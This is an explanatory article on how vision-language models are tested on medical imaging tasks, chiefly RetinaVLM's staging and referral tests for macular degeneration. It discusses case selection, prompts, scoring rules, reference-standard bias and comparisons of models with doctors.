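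The referral mix is more realistic because it reflects the clinic's intake. Of the 95 patients, 66 did not need urgent care, roughly in line with an internal audit by the hospital. But the set includes nobody whom an optician examined and sent home, so it cannot show whether the model would find disease that opticians miss. Holland and colleagues call this set "external", although it comes from the same hospital and the same make of scanner as the archive. The patients are different and came later.

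In an appendix to the preprint, Holland and colleagues tried RetinaVLM on three small collections of other scans, without scoring the results. They saw no loss of quality on images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with the same make of scanner. On images from a different make, the model often did as well but missed obvious signs in several cases. When scans were noisy or did not capture the macula properly, its reports were consistently inaccurate and often failed to mention that the scan was bad. Any clinic will produce some scans like these, so a test has to include them in realistic numbers for its score to apply in practice.

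### What the choice of cases does to the score

Qin and colleagues instead assembled nearly 22,000 images from nine public datasets. For the diagnostic questions they drew equal numbers from each class, which makes it easy to spot a model that gives every image the same answer. On the glaucoma question, 12 of the 13 models scored exactly 50%, the score such a model would get. GPT-4o scored 54%. Conventional image classifiers that the team trained for the task reached 83%, so the images contain enough information for a much higher score. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. Equal classes create a case mix that no clinic has, and a false alarm rate measured on it is a poor guide to how many healthy people a model would refer.

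Testing a model on one dataset can be misleading, because its score can differ widely even between datasets of the same type of image. Qin and colleagues also asked models to name marked structures in photographs of the back of the eye. InternVL-4B, a small open model, had an F1 score of 0.87 on one public dataset of these photographs and 0.04 on another.

RadM-Bench takes half of its cases from Eurorad, a public online teaching collection, and half from routine work at a large hospital in Henan, China, so teaching cases can be compared with everyday ones. Rare diseases make up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.14 out of 3 on the teaching cases when it had the patient's history and selected images, while InternVL3-78B, a Chinese open model, averaged 0.48. o3's lead nearly disappeared on the routine cases, where the scores were 0.79 and 0.75.

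The two halves differ in several ways, so the cause is hard to isolate. The teaching cases have shorter histories, more images and English text, and they are on the public web, where developers may have collected them for training. Given only the history, 9 of the 10 models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching half, while 7 of the 10 did better on common diseases in the routine half. This pattern would be expected if some models remembered famous rare cases, but the routine half has only 31 rare cases. Even the routine half is not a natural sample of a hospital's work, because radiologists drew 40 cases from each of nine specialties.

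ClinEdge lies at the far end. Sharma and colleagues admitted a case only if it had a feature that they expected to mislead a model, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook or a history that contradicts the X-ray. They tested seven systems on the cases, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. Of the 224 answers, 47 (21%) passed. The best systems passed 8 of the 32 cases and the worst passed 5, a gap that chance could easily produce.

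The result deserves attention because these are recent systems, but the cases were built as traps. Eleven of them are multiple-choice, and several of the wrong options are answers the systems had given in free text, which makes the systems more likely to choose them. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their failure rates as everyday error rates. They also had no doctors answer the cases, so it is unknown how many a trainee would have passed.

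### Public and private test data

Hospital records have an advantage over public images because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Holland and colleagues ran their tests on private images, which they planned to release once the wider research project ended in 2026. Releasing the images would let other teams check the results, but models trained afterward might have seen them.

Sharma and colleagues published 4 of their 32 cases and held back the other 28. They ran the tests through the ordinary consumer versions of the systems, so the companies behind them have already received all 32. They also saved each of the 224 conversations as a link and write that anyone can replay them. Each conversation begins with the text and images of a case, so the 28 cases stay secret only as long as their links do. The team may offer AI developers paid testing on the held-back cases, which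 gives it a commercial reason to keep them difficult and secret.

### One slice, several slices or the whole scan

For the staging test, Holland and colleagues used the slice that passes through the fovea, the centre of the macula. This rule is the same for every eye and can be applied without a doctor, but it leaves disease elsewhere in the scan out of the test.

In the referral test, two junior ophthalmologists each looked through the full scans of both eyes and decided how urgently the patient should be seen. After deciding, they picked the slice that best supported their decision, and the model received only that slice. For patients with healthy eyes, they picked a slice through the fovea.

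When a doctor picks the slice, the model doesn't have to search for it, which is a large part of the work. Someone using the model at an optician's would have to find the right slice first or run the model on every slice, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model wrongly saw fluid on 2% of healthy slices, and the errors were independent, a healthy scan of 100 slices would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Neighbouring slices look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2%. The chosen slice also hints at the answer, because the doctor picked it as evidence for a particular answer.

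RadM-Bench measures the value of this kind of help. For each routine case, a radiologist selected a few key images, and the team separately exported the full CT or MRI series as video, with a median of 163 frames per case. The table gives average scores out of 3 on the routine cases.

| Model | History only | History and key images | History and every fifth frame | History and all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
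| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

All four models did worse with the whole scan than with a radiologist's selection of images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better with all the frames than with no images at all. The same held for all eight models that could process all the frames. The RadM-Bench team concludes that the models cannot pick out the slices that matter. That probably explains much of the loss, but some of it may come from the format, because the selected images were stills and the full scans were compressed video. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is worth repeating on current ones.

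The table also shows that, with the history alone, o3 scored three quarters of what it scored with key images. Tests that remove the image, like those in the previous section, are as useful for clinical cases as for examination questions.

During testing, RetinaVLM received no patient history, so it lacked the age, symptoms, eyesight and earlier treatment that a hospital doctor would normally have. This is a handicap, though a history can also mislead. In one ClinEdge case, Sharma and colleagues wrote a history that conflicted with the X-ray. All seven systems chose the right option, but the graders failed three of them for misreading the image.

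The model also did not see earlier scans. Holland and colleagues point out that eye doctors base their decisions on three-dimensional scans taken at several points in time. Earlier scans matter most for the two late wet stages, which make up almost half of the staging test, because a doctor with last month's scan can tell whether fluid is new, shrinking or unchanged. Qin and colleagues also list the lack of data over time as a limitation of their test.

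Finally, the team cropped each slice and resized it for some models. An original slice has 416 by 512 pixels and spans about 6 millimetres of retina. The crop kept the central 384 by 384 pixels, which cuts off a quarter of the width. GPT-4o received the crop at full resolution, while software shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels for LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo and to 192 by 192 for RetinaVLM. GPT-4o therefore had four times as many pixels as RetinaVLM for the same patch of retina, which should have helped it with small signs. The crop could hurt any of the models, because if the slice that a doctor picked had its only pocket of fluid near the edge, the model never received that part of the image.

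### Writing the instruction

Holland and colleagues gave all the models the same instruction for each test. They wrote the instructions by trial and error, judging every model's replies to 30 validation images that were separate from the test images. A sample that small can reveal replies that ignored the question, but it can't show which of two good instructions works better.

In the trials, the models did better when they had to describe the image before answering, and they made fewer mistakes with simple, direct wording. The staging instruction therefore requires a detailed description of the slice, followed by the name of one of the six stages.

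The instruction does not define the stages. This gave RetinaVLM an advantage, because GPT-4o had been given the study's definitions when it wrote RetinaVLM's advanced training questions. The other models had to infer the boundaries between stages. To test whether this mattered, Holland and colleagues added the full definitions to GPT-4o's instruction. Its F1 score fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.29, although it now used all six stages. Missing definitions therefore do not seem to explain its low score. Holland and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can describe the differences between the stages but cannot yet identify them in images.

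The referral instruction includes the rules for the three levels. Any sign of fluid or of a cyst counts as urgent, while milder signs of AMD or wasting of the pigment layer lead to a routine appointment. Including the rules makes the test fairer to models with no prior information about the Southampton clinic, but it also replaces a medical judgment with a search for one kind of sign. A doctor would ask why the fluid is there before deciding what to do.

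RetinaVLM's output changed with the wording of the question, and Holland and colleagues needed extensive trial and error to find wording that reliably produced one of the listed answers. The published scores come from one tuned wording per task, so they are closer to the best the model can do than to what a busy doctor would get by typing a question in their own words.

Other tests suggest how large the effect can be. To check whether Chinese text put the models at a disadvantage, the RadM-Bench team had a language model translate the Chinese histories of the routine cases into English and reran all 10 models. Every model scored lower, with o3 falling from 0.59 to 0.40, so the team found no sign of a disadvantage. It suspects that the translation lost information, which makes the experiment better evidence about the effect of wording than about the effect of language.

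Sharma and colleagues presented six of their cases twice, once with options to choose from and once as an open question. In 16 of the 42 pairs of answers from the seven systems, the system passed one version and failed the other. On a case of wear in the neck, one system passed the multiple-choice version and all seven passed the open one. An open answer can mention every reasonable treatment and still pass, while a multiple-choice answer has to pick one. On a case with several leg injuries, the options seem to have helped by drawing attention to an injury that most systems missed in the open version.

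Repeating a question can also change the answer. Sharma and colleagues noticed that some systems gave different answers to the same case on different dates, but they graded only one answer per case. Holland and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking the most probable next word, a setting consumer products do not usually offer.

### From a written report to a scorable answer

A model that writes freely may state its conclusion late or never reach one, so Holland and colleagues first had the model write a report of up to 500 tokens. Software then added the start of a sentence to the end of the report, such as "My report indicates that the patient", and the model finished it. A program searched the ending for the first listed stage or referral level.

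The unfinished sentence helps any model that rambles, and it makes the score depend only on the ending. A clinic that used the model to draft reports would not have this step, and a doctor reading a draft would notice if the description contradicted the conclusion.

Taking the first match can also record the wrong stage. One response ended by describing the disease as more advanced than early AMD and therefore intermediate, which a program would record as "early". In such cases, and where a model had used different words with the same meaning, a person read the text and entered the stage by hand. If neither the program nor the person could find an answer, the team recorded the response as invalid.

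GPT-4o, the two medical foundation models and RetinaVLM-Base gave many invalid replies in the staging test. RetinaVLM-Specialist gave none, partly because it was trained on this kind of question and partly because of the work that went into the wording. A model that always answers the question has an advantage in a clinic, but it is less clear that it should always answer, since RetinaVLM-Specialist also wrote confident reports on unreadable scans.

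The rule for scoring invalid answers can change a model's score considerably. In the earlier example of a model that stages 6 of 10 images correctly and gives no usable answer for 2, Holland and colleagues' F1 score was 0.67 and plain accuracy was 0.60. Dropping the 2 unusable answers would raise accuracy to 75%, or 6 of 8 images. None of these rules reflects the fact that an invalid answer usually takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a wrong stage may go unnoticed.

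The RadM-Bench team asked for answers in a strict computer-readable format and repaired the few malformed ones by hand, so formatting errors did not lower the models' scores. Qin and colleagues asked for a line beginning "Stage:" followed by a whole number. On their question about the stage of a macular hole, a tear in the centre of the retina, a model that always named the same stage would have scored 25%. Three models scored zero, which suggests that most of their replies contained no usable stage. Another model version, which the team had trained further on eye images, returned empty text.

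Perplexity, a search-based system, gave no answer to four of ClinEdge's open questions because of technical faults. Sharma and colleagues counted these as failures in its pass rate of 4 out of 21 but left them out of its average quality score. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that the pass rate and the average score cover different sets of questions.

### What a study has to state

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that such studies should report. It appeared in September 2025, a month after the RetinaVLM article, and extends a 2015 guideline for all diagnostic tests. It has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised for AI, according to the checklist that accompanies *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol. The additions cover, for example, where the data came from, how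 people labelled them, how software processed them before the test and whether the researchers evaluated the model on outside data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. Authors also have to describe the system's intended use and its place in the clinic's workflow.

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) gives an example of following the list. Its table marks each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not applicable. The study names its three slide scanners and the grade at which a sample counts as cancer. It also states that the AI worked from the images alone, with no access to patient information or the correct answers. Holland and colleagues could report the same for their staging test, but for the referral test they would have to add that the doctors who chose each slice had just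 decided on the answer.

To repeat a test of a VLM, another team would also need the exact prompt, the number of images used to tune the prompt, the model's version and settings, the rule for extracting an answer, and the numbers of hand-corrected and invalid answers. Holland and colleagues publish their exact prompts, crop sizes, code and RetinaVLM itself, and they name the exact version of GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a separate guideline for language models, and recorded the systems, settings and prompts. Because they tested consumer products that companies keep updating, other researchers can check how they graded the saved answers but may never be able to reproduce those answers.

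## Testing disease staging

Researchers score a staging test against a reference standard, the correct stage for every image. No laboratory test gives the stage of AMD, so Holland and colleagues relied on the judgment of eight ophthalmologists, six of whom were the juniors the study compared with RetinaVLM.

### Who decides the correct stage

Two of the six juniors staged each of the 276 images. When they chose the same stage, Holland and colleagues took it as the correct answer. When they disagreed, a panel of two senior ophthalmologists, with 25 and 32 years of experience, decided. Because the panel reviewed only disagreements, if both juniors made the same mistake, it went into the reference standard unnoticed.

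The team then scored the juniors against answers that the juniors had helped to set. This causes incorporation bias, which inflates the juniors' scores.

Suppose that two juniors stage the same 100 images. Both are right on 60, and both pick the same wrong stage on 10. They disagree on the other 30, and each is right on 15 of those. The senior panel picks the right stage for all 30. Each junior is therefore right on 75 images. A model is also right on 75, but its mistakes are unrelated to the juniors' mistakes.

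| The juniors' answers | Images | Reference standard | Each junior truly right | Each junior's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same right stage | 60 | Right | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Same wrong stage | 10 | Wrong | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Different stages | 30 | Right | 15 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 | 85 | 68 |

The juniors gain 10 points from the images on which they made the same mistake. The model loses 7 points on those images because it scores only when it chooses the same wrong stage as they did. It errs on a quarter of these images and has five wrong stages to choose from, so it earns half a point there. The model and the juniors are equally accurate, but their scores end up 17 points apart.

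The bias grows with the number of mistakes the juniors share. If each junior were right on 75 images and they shared 5 mistakes, they would score 80 and the model about 72. With no shared mistakes, the juniors and the model would all score 75.

Under this rule, a junior's score mostly measures agreement with the other junior. When two juniors agree, both count as right. When they differ and the panel sides with one of them, one counts as right and the other as wrong. If they agree on a share a of the images, their average score is

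a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

however accurate they are. In the example a is 0.7, which gives 0.85. Two juniors who never agreed would still average 50%, and two who made all the same mistakes would score 100%. The full results table in the preprint by Holland and colleagues gives the juniors a score of 0.77. If that score pools both juniors' answers for every image, and the panel always sided with one of them, the juniors agreed on about 54% of the images. If the panel sometimes chose a third stage, they agreed more often than that.

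The bias works against the models, so RetinaVLM may be closer to the juniors than the published scores suggest. How much closer depends on how many mistakes the juniors shared, which the seniors could estimate by staging a random sample of the images on which the juniors agreed.

Two of the six juniors wrote the 330 reports used to train RetinaVLM to stage the disease, and their answers also helped set the reference standard. If either of them tends to call a doubtful eye intermediate, the model may have learned to do the same, which would give it an advantage that GPT-4o and the medical foundation models did not have.

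Holland and colleagues also found that RetinaVLM's errors reflected differences between the British and Austrian ophthalmologists' stage definitions. The model tended not to count scar-like tissue as a sign of inactive wet disease. The researchers plan to use the same group of ophthalmologists for training and testing. That would probably raise the model's score, but some of the gain would come from a closer match between the definitions used in training and testing.

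### More independent reference standards

One remedy is a panel that includes none of the readers. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports*, applied this design to TNM staging, which records the size of the tumour (T) and whether the cancer has spread to lymph nodes (N) or distant organs (M). Two senior radiologists set the reference standard for 552 patients across six types of cancer. Five junior radiologists and three versions of ChatGPT staged the same patients independently. The models worked from written scan reports, so the study tests whether they can apply staging rules, not whether they can read images. The same design would work for images, but the seniors would have to stage every image instead of only the disputed ones.

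A senior panel can still be wrong, and for some diseases a biopsy (a tissue sample that a pathologist examines) gives a more reliable answer. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 90 growths on the surface of the eye, using the pathology report as the reference standard. Three specialists also assessed each growth without knowing the pathology result. The study compared GPT-4o with the specialists separately, because a model can agree with specialists and still be wrong. Biopsies have a drawback too, because the test can include only patients whose doctors were worried enough to take a sample. In this study, 40 of the 90 growths were cancerous or precancerous, a much higher share than a general eye clinic would see.

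Doctors stage AMD without retinal biopsies, but later scans can sometimes settle a doubtful case. The Southampton archive holds 44,633 images of 6,152 eyes, about seven per eye. If two juniors saw no fluid in an eye and a scan a few weeks later showed a large pool of it, a panel would have reason to re-examine the first image. But later scans can't replace the panel, because the fluid may have appeared between the two visits.

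### RetinaVLM's staging scores

The table gives the scores from the preprint's full results table. Holland and colleagues calculated each interval by redrawing the test images at random 1,000 times. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because some patients contributed more than one image.

| Reader | Micro F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.07 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.11 | 0.08–0.16 |
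| Always naming the commonest stage | 0.27 | |
| RetinaVLM-Base | 0.30 | 0.24–0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.27–0.38 |
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 0.63 | 0.58–0.69 |
| RETFound (image only) | 0.63 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 0.77 | 0.72–0.82 |

The journal article reports two of these scores inconsistently. Its results section gives 0.33 for RetinaVLM-Base and 0.29 for GPT-4o, but its methods section gives 0.30 for RetinaVLM-Base and its abstract gives 0.33 for GPT-4o. The table agrees with the methods section and the abstract, so its figures are safer to use. The 0.29 may come from the extra experiment in which GPT-4o received the stage definitions, where it also scored 0.29. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, because the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. The juniors' score is 0.78 in the article's text and 0.77 in the table.

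All of RetinaVLM-Specialist's replies named a stage, so its micro F1 of 0.63 is also its accuracy: it staged about 174 of the 276 images correctly. GPT-4o sometimes failed to name a stage, so its accuracy is lower than its F1 score. If v is the share of replies without a valid stage, then

accuracy = F1 × (1 − v/2)

If a fifth of GPT-4o's replies were invalid, for example, its 0.33 would correspond to an accuracy of 30%.

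Inactive late wet AMD was the most common stage, with 75 of the 276 images, so giving that answer every time would be right for 27% of them. GPT-4o and RetinaVLM-Base did only slightly better than that, and the two medical foundation models did much worse. Med-Flamingo either labelled an image healthy or gave no valid stage. GPT-4o's score comes from a 2024 version, so it is poor evidence of what the general-purpose models of late 2026 can do.

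RetinaVLM-Specialist scored 14 points below the juniors, and the two intervals do not overlap. The article's abstract describes the model's staging and referral performance as comparable to that of junior ophthalmologists. The results section more accurately states that the model approached the juniors in staging but did not match them. Incorporation bias could explain part of the gap, but the study has no data that would justify treating the model and the juniors as equal.

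Both the model and the juniors had the most trouble with inactive late wet AMD. Holland and colleagues attribute this to the signs it shares with intermediate and active wet disease. When an inactive eye had few abnormalities, RetinaVLM-Specialist sometimes called it intermediate. The model also reported fluid that was not there, which moved an eye up to active wet disease under the study's rules.

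### A classifier that cannot write

RETFound, the image encoder that cannot write text, scored the same as RetinaVLM-Specialist. RETFound's developers had trained it on more than 700,000 OCT images, as well as other images. Holland and colleagues took the disease stage from each of the 330 reports used to train RetinaVLM-Specialist and trained a single layer on top of RETFound to predict it. RETFound summarizes each image as 1,024 numbers, which the layer uses to choose among six stages. The layer has about 6,000 adjustable parameters, compared with more than 8 million in RetinaVLM's adapter.

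Holland and colleagues conclude from the tie that both models have reached the performance limit on this dataset. The tie could also mean that both learned all they could from the 330 training reports. The same two juniors wrote those reports, and the less experienced one wrote more than two thirds of them. A test with more training reports, or with reports by other ophthalmologists, could distinguish these explanations.

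The light training that RETFound received probably did not limit its performance. In *VOLMO*, Qin, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained RETFound to recognize 12 eye conditions and signs. Adjusting only the last layer gave an average F1 of 80.9%, compared with 78.2% for adjusting the whole network.

The tie also helps explain why RetinaVLM improved so much between its two versions. RetinaVLM-Base scored only 0.30 after training on 41,926 images, but its training questions were mostly about whether a particular sign was present. RETFound never had that training and reached 0.63 with stage labels for 330 images. A good image encoder therefore seems to need only a few hundred labelled examples to reach this level. For a clinic that wanted only the stage, the classifier would do as well as the VLM and be much cheaper to train and run. A clinic might still prefer a VLM because it can explain its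 answer and follow new instructions, which a staging score doesn't measure.

### Seeing the signs behind the stage

Holland and colleagues tested ten signs of AMD, which they call biomarkers, and scored each one separately. The table shows the F1 scores and how many of the 396 images had each sign.

| Sign | Images with the sign | LLaVA-Med | GPT-4o | RetinaVLM-Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid under the retina | 25 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
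| Fluid within the retina | 62 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Hypertransmission | 122 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Subretinal hyperreflective material | 60 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Detachment of the pigment layer | 70 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Drusen | 107 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Wasting of the pigment layer | 155 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Elevation of the pigment layer | 150 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Double-layer sign (a shallow split beneath the retina) | 27 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
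| Small bright specks | 81 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

RetinaVLM-Specialist and GPT-4o each did better on five of the ten signs, and their averages were close, at 0.53 and 0.50. RetinaVLM-Specialist still staged disease almost twice as well, probably because it was better on hypertransmission, hyperreflective material and fluid. These signs determine the three late stages, which make up 57% of the staging test. GPT-4o's largest leads were on small bright specks, elevation of the pigment layer and the double-layer sign, none of which defines a stage under the study's rules.

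RetinaVLM-Specialist also detected larger signs more often than smaller ones. It found 80% of large pools of fluid under the retina, 78% of large pools within it and 84% of cases of severe hypertransmission. Holland and colleagues describe the figures for severe signs as very high sensitivity, but a model that misses one in five large pools of fluid will overlook active disease in some patients. They recommend an encoder that can detect smaller features. Qin and colleagues designed VOLMO with this problem in mind. Its encoder cuts an image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, while RetinaVLM's encoder receives a single crop of 192 by 192 pixels from the middle of a slice at half resolution.

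The labels for this test are weaker than those for staging. One junior clinician labelled each image, with no second reader or panel, so the study has no human score to compare with the models'. Only 25 images showed fluid under the retina, so a few doubtful labels could change the score for that sign considerably.

The team also used Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an image most influenced an output, to map the regions behind particular phrases in RetinaVLM-Specialist's reports. The maps often covered the right area. In one case, a report described fluid under the retina that was not there, and the map centred on a patch of hypertransmission. Such maps can help researchers find what led to a model's error, but Holland and colleagues only inspected examples and did not measure how often the maps were right.

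### Common and rare stages

Micro F1 counts every image equally, so the common stages dominate it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual stages, which gives a rare stage the same weight as a common one. The choice between them can change which model scores higher.

In *VOLMO*, Qin and colleagues report macro F1 for staging diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4. They trained a small VLM, VOLMO-2B, on eye images and articles, and compared it with RETFound and two sizes of MedGemma on photographs from EyePACS, a US collection. Their published figures imply that about 74% of the photographs show stage 0, 6% show stage 1, 15% show stage 2, and 2% to 3% show each of stages 3 and 4. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy, estimated from these shares. All figures in the table are percentages.

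| Model | Sensitivity, stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Macro F1 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLMO-2B | 68 | 44 | 39 | 63 | 71 | 46.8 | 63 |
| MedGemma-4B | 96 | 19 | 32 | 37 | 68 | 45.9 | 79 |
| RETFound | 82 | 10 | 35 | 53 | 61 | 43.4 | 69 |
| MedGemma-27B | 98 | 8 | 24 | 20 | 77 | 39.7 | 79 |
| Always naming stage 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 | 74 |

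VOLMO-2B has the highest macro F1 and the lowest accuracy. It is less accurate than a rule that calls every eye healthy, because it assigns a disease stage to almost a third of healthy eyes. However, it finds 63% of stage 3 cases, compared with 37% for MedGemma-4B. A clinic most worried about missing severe disease might therefore accept VOLMO-2B's false alarms, but a screening service with few specialists might not be able to handle them. Staging studies should publish results for each stage, because macro F1 and accuracy don't show these differences.

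Specialist training made a much larger difference for macular holes. With equal numbers of scans from each of three stages, VOLMO-2B reached a macro F1 of 92.6% and RETFound 68.1%, while the two MedGemma models scored 22.0% and 19.8%. LLaVA-Med assigned every scan to the most advanced stage. LMOD, the earlier test of eye images by Qin and colleagues, used the same public collection of macular hole scans. In that test, GPT-4o staged 19.7% of them correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four stages, while a conventional neural network trained for the task staged 98.2% correctly. So the scans contain enough information for staging, but general-purpose models of that period could not extract it.

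VOLMO-2B and the conventional network were both trained on images from the same collection as the test images, which makes the task easier than it would be in a new hospital. On the simpler task of detecting whether an eye has AMD, VOLMO-2B's F1 fell from 90.3% on test images from its training collections to 64.6% on images from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Qin and colleagues did not include human readers in their staging tests, so the results don't show how the models compare with junior clinicians.

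### Near misses and wrong branches

F1 and accuracy treat all wrong stages alike. For a disease that progresses in one direction, a mistake of one stage is usually less serious than a mistake of three. Researchers often account for this with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. The ordinary version is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In the biopsy study by De Luca and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers matched the pathology reports on whether a growth was benign for 71 of 90 growths, or 79%. Chance alone would produce 50%, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.58. De Luca and colleagues report the same value, 0.58, for GPT-4o's agreement with the three specialists.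 This may be a coincidence, or the paper may have attached the figure to the wrong comparison.

Quadratic-weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the square of its distance:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of stages, O_ij is the number of images with true stage i that the reader placed in stage j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. For example, a test for a disease with three stages might have 40 mild, 20 moderate and 40 severe images. Two models each stage 80 images correctly, so both have 80% accuracy. The first calls 10 mild and 10 severe images moderate, and its weighted kappa is 0.86. The second calls 10 mild images severe and 10 severe images mild, and its weighted kappa is 0.50.

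This measure suits diabetic retinopathy, whose stages form a sequence. Developers can also build the sequence into the model, as *A Text-Guided Lesion Mining Vision–Language Ordinal Classification Framework for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* does. The six stages of AMD do not form a single sequence. Healthy, early and intermediate follow one another, but intermediate disease can then progress to either late dry or late wet disease, which are separate branches. Inactive and active wet disease also have no fixed order, because treatment can make active disease inactive, and it can later become active again.

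Numbering the six stages from 0 to 5 in the study's order would produce misleading penalties. Mistaking active wet disease for inactive wet disease would be a one-step error with a penalty of 1/25, the same as for the much less serious mistake of calling an eye with early disease healthy. Mistaking late dry disease for active wet disease would have a penalty of 4/25 because the numbering puts a stage between them, even though an eye need never pass through that stage.

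Holland and colleagues avoided this problem by using micro F1, which does not depend on the order of the stages. Clinicians could instead agree on a penalty for each mistake before the test, based on what it would mean for the patient. Publishing the full table of true against named stages, as Holland and colleagues did in a figure, lets readers apply their own penalties.

### Newer models against doctors

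Studies from 2026 have tested newer general-purpose models on cancer staging, with doctors reading the same images. In *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography*, researchers at Tohoku University in Japan collected scans from 120 consecutive patients with cancer of the oesophagus. These scans show where the body takes up a radioactive form of sugar, which tumours absorb strongly. Six OpenAI models and four doctors (a nuclear medicine specialist, a surgeon and two radiology residents) judged whether the cancer had spread to lymph nodes or distant organs.

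Morton reports in *Physicians superior to LLMs in interpreting PET imaging* that the models were right on 34% to 78% of patients, depending on the model and the question, and the doctors on 60% to 85%. GPT-5 was the best model overall, but it judged the lymph nodes in the chest correctly in only 63% of patients. The doctors were significantly better on the lymph nodes in the chest and abdomen and on the overall lymph node stage. Their range combines the specialist's scores with the residents', so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 matched the residents.

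The readers in this study were given only the location of the tumour and a flat front view of the body, which keeps the brightest point along each line of sight. The reference standard appears to come from the original radiology reports, whose writers could consult the full scan. This avoids incorporation bias if none of the four doctors wrote those reports. However, some reference answers may have depended on details missing from the flat image, which would lower everyone's score.

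He and colleagues (2026), whose study is summarized in OC Academy's *AI Models Match Resident Axillary Ultrasound Diagnostics*, used biopsies as the standard in a study of breast cancer. They collected ultrasound images of suspicious armpit lymph nodes from 718 patients, all of whom had had a node biopsy. Two inexperienced residents, two expert breast radiologists and three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) judged whether each node contained cancer.

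| Reader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert radiologists | 83% | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Inexperienced residents | 76% | 92% | About 60% (estimate) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | | |

The residents' specificity is an estimate that assumes about half of the nodes contained cancer. The rounded figures for GPT-5.2 suggest this proportion but do not give its exact value.

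This is a fairer comparison with junior doctors than RetinaVLM's staging test because none of the readers helped set the standard. GPT-5.2's accuracy did not differ significantly from the residents', and the experts beat all other readers. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a similar order, with a modern foundation model beating less experienced clinicians but not matching the experts.

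GPT-5.2 and the residents had similar accuracy but made very different mistakes. Among 100 nodes with cancer, the residents would miss 8 and GPT-5.2 would miss 24. Among 100 nodes without cancer, the residents would raise about 40 false alarms and GPT-5.2 would raise 20. OC Academy suggests using the model as a supervised second reader to reduce false alarms by junior radiologists. That would help only if the residents could tell when the model had wrongly cleared a node. Otherwise, they would miss more cancerous nodes in exchange for fewer needless biopsies.

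## Testing referral decisions

To refer a patient, a reader must identify what the scan shows, as in staging a disease, and then apply a rule to the findings to decide what should happen next. Holland and colleagues used the Southampton clinic's three levels: within two weeks, within 18 weeks or no referral.

Rules like this vary between services. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that hold online consultations, also has three levels of urgency: go to an emergency department now, visit a clinic within days, or make an appointment when convenient. Its lowest level includes an appointment "in a week or two", but in Southampton an appointment within two weeks is the highest level. A model can therefore assess an eye correctly and give advice that suits one service but not another.

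The two kinds of referral error also cause very different harm. A false alarm takes up an urgent appointment and worries a patient, while a missed case of active wet AMD can lead to sight loss that later treatment will not reverse. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes the same problem in optic neuropathy, a disease of the nerve between the eye and the brain. A doctor far from a specialist centre must decide whether to trust a model's advice when a missed case may mean permanent loss of vision in that eye.

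### Rebuilding the urgent-referral results

Holland and colleagues scored referral by F1 for the urgent level alone. Their published figures are enough to recover the counts behind the scores. Of the 95 patients, 29 needed urgent referral. RetinaVLM-Specialist found 23 of them and missed 6. Because 42.5% of its urgent calls were wrong, it must have made 40 in total, of which 17 were false alarms. These counts give an F1 score of 46 / (46 + 17 + 6) = 0.67, as published.

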